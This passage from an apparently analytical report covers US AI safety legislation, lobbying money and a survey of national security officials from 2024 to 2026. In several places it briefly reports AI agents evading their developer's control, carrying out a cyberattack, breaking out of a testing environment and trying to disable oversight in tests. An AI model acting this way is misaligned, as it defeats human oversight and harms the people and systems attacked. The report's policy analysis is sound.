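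Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but gave three main objections to the bill.

1. The bill selected models by size and cost, so it could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security.
2. It applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting.
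3. It did not rest on enough evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

The first objection is a reason to add some smaller models to the law, not to leave out the large ones. The second assumes, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that danger comes from how people use a model, but regulating use would do little about a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The third is the most reasonable, and resembles Sunak's case for measuring risks before regulating them. Newsom also mentioned that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gave him an economic reason for caution.

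### A legal definition of catastrophe

After the veto, several states' bills shifted from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A report Newsom had ordered recommended openness about how companies develop models, and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, along those lines. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists a large service workers' union and the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body, among its supporters. Anthropic also endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

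The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to either of these outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it.

The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

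1. giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in share prices.

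The third item is loss of control, so a fear that critics associate with doomers is now part of California law. But the law's threshold for harm is far below extinction. A legislator who finds the idea of extinction absurd could still have voted for SB 53 out of concern about one bad cyberattack. In its findings, the legislature wrote that "there is concern" about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but did not estimate how likely any of them is.

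SB 53's duties are much lighter than those in SB 1047. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must follow it. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risk from models it uses internally, which Trump's June 2026 order does not require. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer in this group. SB 53 does not set a level of risk above which a company must stop. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

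Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 only partly explain why he signed SB 53. SB 53 also selects models by size, covering those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so his warning about smaller models applies equally to it. He had more evidence by then, including his own experts' report, but SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered at least as much as that evidence.

The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 exposed a serious weakness in a law meant to give early warning. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded the company's control. That conduct fits the law's definition, but the harm was far too small to meet it. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher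 catastrophic risk. OpenAI's duty to report may therefore have depended on whether its agents had deceived the company as well as escaped.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill it passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the technology industry lobbied her to weaken it. She signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the result as a compromise between the industry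 and sponsors who had wanted stronger rules.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the third state law built on the same template. It mainly adds an annual audit by an independent third party. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the audits will start in 2028.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Deadlines | Penalties |
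|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force January 2026; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, follow rules from a new state office | In force January 2027; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
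| Illinois, SB 315 | Nearly the same as California | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits and more protection for internal whistleblowers | In force January 2027; audits from 2028 | Civil penalties, enforced much as in the other two states |

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Requires Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Labs*, so every Republican who voted in the House supported a law on catastrophic AI risk. The unanimous House vote is good evidence that the subject was respectable in both parties. It is weaker evidence that members felt strongly about it, because none of the leading AI laboratories has its headquarters in Illinois and they already had to meet similar rules in California. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, endorsed the three-state approach as the basis for a national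 standard and called it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California has begun to go further. Newsom signed two more laws in 2026, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Under SB 813, the state will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law restores SB 1047's requirement for an off switch.

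### The 99 to 1 vote

Congress can pre-empt the states' laws. Pre-emption means that a federal law or policy blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from its version of the bill.

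The 99–1 vote is very weak evidence of senators' views on extinction risk, because many had other reasons to oppose the moratorium. Child-safety campaigners wanted to keep state laws on chatbots and sexual images. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, and others who supported creators worried about copyright. Republican governors objected to Washington taking power from the states. No state had yet enacted a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, so senators were mostly protecting other kinds of law. Even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

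In December 2025 Trump tried again, this time without Congress. He signed an order that supported a "minimally burdensome" national policy and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with it, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the department would have to persuade a court to strike it down. The accounting firm KPMG thought it was unclear whether the government would use the order against the three frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois followed the next summer.

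The administration had more influence over Republican legislators, who risked a quarrel with the president if they regulated AI in a Republican state, though such a quarrel could help a Democrat in New York. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's legislature that it opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. The bill did not become law.

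### Federal bills before the election

Members of Congress who wanted a national AI law had to decide how far it should override state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would impose duties on frontier developers and pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

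Obernolte and Trahan responded with a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act. It has three sponsors from each party and was referred to committee on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A press release from Trahan's office cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in comments published by Capitol Releases.

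The next push came on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune were negotiating a Senate bill. A Senate aide and a lobbyist described a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

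Other members revived older bills. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were asking for a vote on a federal programme to assess AI systems. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about what agents could do to computer networks. Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran wanted developers to build in an off switch that a human could activate, a requirement much like one Newsom had vetoed.

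In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a broad coalition asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They said the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signatories adopting this language of AI-safety campaigners included Consumer Reports, known for testing cars, Common Cause, known for campaigning for fair elections, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

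None of this produced a law before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and the House left for a six-week recess. By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled, and a frustrated Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement on the bill (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The only AI measure that had a plausible chance of passing Congress that autumn concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

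### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a much stricter bill the week before Coxon resigned. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban developers from building AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist attempts to shut it down, according to Common Dreams. It would also pause "advanced" AI development until a new federal body set safety rules. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) adds that the bill would outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

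Sanders based his case on the industry's own warnings. Common Dreams quoted him saying that even AI's developers admit it "could threaten the future of humanity". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, gave one such warning. He considered present models low-risk but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Polling for the bill was favourable, but its support in Congress is harder to judge. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, also wanted a pause, and argued that even a 5% chance of an AI-made bioweapon or an economic collapse was too great.

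Under the earlier assumptions about deaths from delay, a pause that removed a tenth of the risk would be justified for about 13 years at Hubinger's p(doom) of 10%, but only about 48 days at Beyer's one in 1,000. A person's view of the bill should therefore depend heavily on their p(doom), but their view of SB 53 should not.

Reason's main criticism, as its headline suggests, is that the ban would cover AI that already exists. That is a serious problem if the list of precursor traits is loose, because in tests models have already tried to disable oversight, and models already surpass most people at mathematics and programming. A court would need a definition precise enough to distinguish a dangerous system from a useful one. Tighter drafting might solve that problem, but foreign companies could still build the systems that American companies were banned from building.

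In November Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would apply to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This ban is easier to defend than a broader one because it targets the process that could make AI advance faster than anyone can check it, and it would leave most uses of AI alone. But AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so legislators would have to specify how much of the work humans must still do or supervise.

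### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), so the result is not a mandate for any of these bills, but it changes who decides which bills get a hearing. Lieu and Bill Foster want a select committee on AI with subpoena power, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, is reportedly open to it.

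By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards.
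- **The MONITOR Act**, by the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a company released an advanced model.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, by Trahan, relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

None of the three would pre-empt stronger state laws, although the Senate negotiators had planned in September to pre-empt them. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy said that the SAFE AI Act left room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

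The SAFE AI Act would also let the government's testing centre limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research, which is close to Casar's narrower proposal. Beyer had asked for a "very light touch" in 2024, but by November 2026 he was citing recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts", and wanted a law that could block a model's release.

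The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months, even though frontier models change every few months. It has one Republican sponsor, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump, who in September called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, could veto it.

### Which bills passed

| Measure | Strongest power | How supporters argued for it | Result by December 2026 |
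|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Liability, off switch, large fines | Preventing catastrophe | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Published safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | Transparency about catastrophic risk | All three became law |
| Moratorium on state laws | Ten years without most state AI laws | Innovation and the race with China | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
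| Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Blocking models and overriding state laws | Guardrails after rogue-agent incidents | Talks stalled |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban and a pause | Preventing extinction | Did not pass |
| SAFE AI Act | Blocking models and limiting the pace of progress | Public safety after the break-ins | In draft |

Bills that supporters defended by talking about extinction have done worse than bills about transparency, but the wording may not be the cause, because the extinction bills also demanded much more of companies. The best comparison is between California's SB 1047 and SB 53, which had the same author, went to the same governor and addressed the same kind of catastrophe. Only SB 53, which imposed lighter duties, became law. The comparison is imperfect because AI improved a good deal in the year between the bills, and Newsom had his experts' report by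 the time he considered the second. It still suggests that legislators can include loss of control in a statute without much difficulty, provided the statute demands little of companies.

The three laws that passed mainly help officials find out how large the risk is. None lets a state official stop a company from releasing a model, however alarming the published assessment is. When the Trump administration forced a model off the market in June 2026, it used export controls because Congress had never given it a power designed for that purpose.

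## Money, lobbying and the charge of self-interest

Supporters and opponents of these laws often accuse each other of being motivated by money. Some accelerationists say that AI companies and rich donors spread fear of catastrophe to get rules that suit them. Some safety campaigners say that investors pay politicians to ignore a danger the industry's own scientists describe. If the first charge is right, the rules that AI companies support should hurt their competitors more than they hurt the companies themselves, and the warnings should have started when the companies and donors had something to gain. If the second is right, the politicians should have received the money before they formed their opinions.

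### Sacks and Clark

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay that began as a speech, on 13 October 2025, two weeks after California enacted SB 53 with the company's support. Clark (2025) wrote that AI systems were showing signs of being aware of their own situation. He saw this as a symptom of something nobody could fully explain or predict, and called it "inherently very scary". According to 404 Media, he compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

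David Sacks replied on X, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and calling it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

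Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Dario Amodei responded on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), promising to speak "honestly about risks and benefits" and saying he strongly agreed with Vice President Vance that AI should help people as much as possible. That December he met Trump officials and senators from both parties to repair the relationship (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*).

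Amodei's promise of honesty doesn't answer the charge of regulatory capture, because a company seeking it would make the same promise. Sacks's claim about startups doesn't fit SB 53, which puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so hardly any startups have to do anything under it. Sacks also overstates Anthropic's part by calling it "principally responsible", because Scott Wiener had already got the stricter SB 1047 through the legislature in 2024, and Anthropic had asked him to soften it.

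### Would a company seeking capture act like this?

A company can gain from a rule that binds it if the business it takes from weakened rivals is worth more than its own cost of complying. A safety rule that cost every developer $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue from a company with $10 billion, 1% from one with $500 million and 10% from one with $50 million. The largest company might welcome the rule, so Anthropic's support for laws that apply to itself does not disprove the charge of self-interest.

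The revenue threshold in SB 53 is better evidence against the charge of self-interest. It exempts the small companies that fixed compliance costs would hurt most, and a company trying to keep out newcomers would want them covered. Other policies Amodei favours fit the charge more closely. Tighter controls on chip exports to China, for example, would directly hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, whatever their effect on security.

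His call for a slowdown is harder to interpret. If every company slows down together, the leader keeps its lead, which is why Karpf distrusted the proposal. But a fast-growing company gives up a lot of revenue by releasing new models later. Self-interest and concern about risk are easiest to tell apart when a company accepts a loss that its rivals don't, and Anthropic's record is mixed. It withheld Mythos and refused the Defense Department's terms, which lost it federal business, but it also dropped its 2023 safety pledge.

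Sacks's dare that Anthropic and OpenAI slow down on their own was a harsh test of this kind, because a sincere person could refuse for fear of letting someone else take the lead.

The timing of Amodei's warnings counts against the charge of self-interest, because he co-wrote a paper in 2016 on accidents that AI systems might cause, five years before he helped found Anthropic. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are university scientists who have no frontier model to sell. A critic who attributes their warnings to money has to point to funding from philanthropists rather than companies.

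### The philanthropists

Wealthy donors fund a network of people working on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a think tank whose staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

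Campaigning groups have large donors too. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The institute also pays online creators to make videos and other content about AI.

So part of the first charge is true. A few donors may have paid for many of the think tanks, congressional aides and YouTube channels that raise the same worry, so each may not be an independent opinion. The donations also bought influence, since a fellow in a senator's office can bring a subject to the senator's attention.

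Funding ties don't show that anyone changed their mind for money, because funders usually choose people who already agree with them. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one would help to distinguish the effect of funding from that of selection. The charge of self-interest also fits philanthropists less well than companies, because most grants bring no financial return. Moskovitz is a partial exception, because he was an early investor in Anthropic.

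### The super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that can take unlimited donations and spend them on elections, as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Two networks of AI super PACs took part in the 2026 midterms, each with one arm supporting Democrats and another supporting Republicans.

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave it $125 million, according to election filings cited in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets most of its support from Anthropic.

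Public First's money is harder to trace. Its parent, Public First Action, is a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. Koltai found that Anthropic had given the parent $40 million and that the parent had passed $24.3 million to its super PACs. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gifts could not go towards elections. If the parent kept to that, other donors paid for the advertisements, and the public can't see who they were. Anthropic's gifts may still have helped by covering costs that those donors would otherwise have paid. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own.

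Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Its sister non-profit, Build American AI, had about $50 million on hand in August and planned to spend millions of it defending data centres in battleground states, as Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported.

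*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), which draws on election filings, reports that AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That is less than 1% of the $11 billion that political advertisers had spent on the midterms by late October. Cryptocurrency super PACs spent more than twice as much, $170.5 million. The AI donors were making a serious effort, but their spending was far too small to secure a Congress of their choosing.

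### One primary in New York

More than a quarter of the $79 million went to one race, the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million.

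Bores lost despite having nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so Leading the Future, which had opposed Bores, gained no ally from his defeat. Its spending may still have frightened other legislators, as such spending is usually meant to do. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI instead.

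Both networks then became much less active. By late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, by Sledge's count. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the donors had noticed how much voters disliked data centres and feared for their jobs. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

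### Results and advertisements

The table shows the results of some of the closer general-election races, using figures from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Some of the money went to the candidates' earlier primaries.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), including an allied pro-data-centre group | None | Graham lost |
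| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | None | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th District | None | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | None | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |
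| Nebraska, Senate | None | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Public First did slightly better in these races, but Democrats won six of the seven in a year when they took both chambers, so party is enough to explain the results without AI. White's figure for South Carolina is lower, at nearly $4.1 million, but either sum would be the most AI donors spent on a competitive general election. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, attacked her over the money, calling her "Data Center Darline".

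A group's overall win rate would be even less informative, because a group can raise it with small gifts to candidates who are certain to win. Such gifts earn goodwill but don't change who sits in Congress. The crypto network Fairshake, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, backed winners in 86 of its 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

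Voters often couldn't have learned from the ads that AI was at stake. Koltai's analysis for Bellingcat covered more than 300 online video campaigns, many of which did not mention it. Leading the Future funded an ad that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", and another that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also changed their tone about Trump to suit the audience. Political consultants use whatever message works in a district, so an ad that omits AI is weak evidence of what the donor believes. But when the ads omit AI, the winner can't claim to have won an argument about it.

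Candidates were more willing to raise the subject. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran paid messages about holding technology companies to account, and found only two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns for tougher rules and wanted to convince Democrats that the message worked. Few of these messages were about catastrophe. The most common theme linked technology companies and data centres to living costs or corruption. One ad attacked the Republican Eli Crane over Jeff Bezos and handouts for data centres, although Crane had asked whether AI might destroy humanity.

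### Meetings with British ministers

British election law restricts this kind of spending much more tightly, so access to ministers is a better measure of influence there. By one count, UK ministers held at least 530 meetings with the industry about AI between late 2024 and late 2025, or about ten a week. At the department that leads on AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one.

The imbalance is large, but many of those meetings may have had little to do with safety rules. Ministers also meet technology companies to discuss investment, data centres, skills and software for public services, which a campaign group can't offer. "Industry" also includes companies that want regulation as well as those that don't. Anthropic signed an agreement with the British government during this period.

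ControlAI's meetings aren't comparable either, because it mostly briefed backbenchers and peers, who can sign a statement but can't draft a government bill. The companies may well be part of the reason Labour's promised AI bill hasn't appeared, but we can't tell from the number of meetings whether they mattered more than the government's own indecision.

### What a financial interest proves

The second charge, that industry money explains why people dismiss the risk, fits the timing poorly. Marc Andreessen published his manifesto almost two years before Leading the Future existed, so he was paying to promote a view he already held. Narayanan and Kapoor reached their sceptical conclusions at a university. The charge is more plausible for politicians, who need money to campaign, but many of those the networks supported were electorally safe or already sympathetic. To show that donations changed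 votes, someone would have to compare members' votes before and after they received money, or compare their votes with those of similar members who received none.

Donors' political spending doesn't reliably predict their own companies' public positions either. Brockman was funding a campaign to override state laws while OpenAI endorsed the approach of three of those laws, and Altman later backed Amodei's call to slow down. OpenAI may be hedging, or its leaders may disagree.

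Both camps now have rich backers with a stake in AI, so pointing to money doesn't favour either of them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million given by AI companies and a few individuals to groups on both sides. It objects that so few people can afford to take part, which is a good criticism of how America funds elections, whoever is right about AI.

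Filings and meeting records show how hard people are lobbying and whom they can reach, but not whether they believe what they say. Even an insincere warning may be true. A financial interest is a reason to discount someone's word, especially on claims that outsiders can't check, such as what an unreleased model can do. It hardly matters when outsiders can check the claim, such as whether Mythos had found real software flaws.

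The expected-loss rule has no term for who profits from a measure. Regulatory capture would still affect r and C, because a measure designed to protect one company may remove little of the risk and cost its competitors a great deal. Someone who suspects capture can therefore look for it in the measure's text, for example in SB 53's revenue threshold, without guessing what Clark or Sacks privately believes.

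## What officials and experts say when surveyed

Surveys are a useful check on speeches, signatures and votes because officials have less reason to please a donor, a party or a president when they answer confidentially than when they speak publicly.

### 111 national security practitioners

The most relevant survey of American officials appeared in September 2026. Between 30 April and 15 July, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked 111 people who work on national security more than 70 questions. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of them had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 21% in the intelligence agencies. The respondents included former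 under secretaries and retired generals.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority gave less than 1% |
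| How much risk of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of leading in AI? | 35% said less than 1%; 26% said 5% or more, including 12% who said 20% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

The first two answers are hard to reconcile. The median respondent saw a one in three chance of losing control of AI within a decade, yet 60% put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 below 5%. The wording may explain some of this. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the first question as asking about AI that "operates outside human control", while the press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds "with no way to regain it". If respondents had the longer version in mind, many of them think AI could escape permanently without killing millions. Otherwise, they may have counted a loss of control lasting a few days, or people gradually handing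 decisions over to machines. 39% ranked that gradual handover among the top three AI threats to national security. The middle half of the loss-of-control estimates ranged from 15% to 75%, which suggests that respondents were not all picturing the same event.

IST's own staff have overstated this result. The press release said that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", but 33% was the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected the scenario. Half gave that probability or a higher one, and at least a quarter thought the scenario more likely than not, since the top quarter of answers began at 75%. Most respondents were not "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the lead author described them that way at the launch, according to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually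 Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

Respondents worried most about people misusing AI. When asked for the top three threats from AI to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. They split evenly, 39% to 39%, on whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI. Among the 42 respondents who took an optional section on cybersecurity, nobody was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits in cyberspace. About half said that regaining control would depend on how the system was built.

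Respondents were moderate on policy. Asked to choose between speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Only 10% would prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind the leading laboratories are trying to build.

### What "at or above" means

IST's headline finding was that 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. To get this figure, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's estimate of the risk with the same person's limit. Only 56 of the 111 had given definite answers to both questions. Converted from percentages into people, the results were:

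- 25 people (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit
- 9 people (16%) put both in the same range
- 22 people (39%) put the risk in a lower range than their limit.

The majority therefore depends on the nine people in the middle, and there is no way to tell whether they put the risk above or below their own limit. Someone who thinks the risk is 1.5% and would accept 4% falls in the same range on both questions, from 1% to just under 5%, and presumably finds the risk acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues claim in a chart heading that most experts place the risk above their own threshold, but the figure is 45%, which is less than a majority.

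The 61% figure also leaves out half the respondents. It represents 34 of 56 people, and those 34 are 31% of everyone who took the survey. Even if the 56 had been a random sample of American national security officials, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could have been just under half.

The finding is still informative because it fits well with the low estimates of catastrophe. An official who puts the risk at 2% and would accept only 0.5% belongs to the 61%. That official thinks a disaster is very unlikely but still finds the risk too high, which is close to the position Beyer and Sunak took in public. Since 35% of respondents would accept only a risk below 1%, many of the 61% may have answered as they did because they tolerate little risk, not because they expect a disaster.

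It does not follow that they would support a slowdown, since they may doubt that American restraint would reduce the risk.

### Who answered, and who paid

IST staff sent 350 invitations through their professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for 30 to 50 minutes' work. They did not try to draw a representative sample, and 85% of respondents already dealt with AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. The results therefore describe officials and experts who follow AI closely, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably over-represents people who consider AI an important policy issue.

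Self-selection can greatly affect survey results on this subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, surveyed before the speakers began, gave a median of about 50% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a nearly identical question in 2023. AI had improved in the meantime and the wording differed slightly, but most of the tenfold gap probably comes from who attends such an event.

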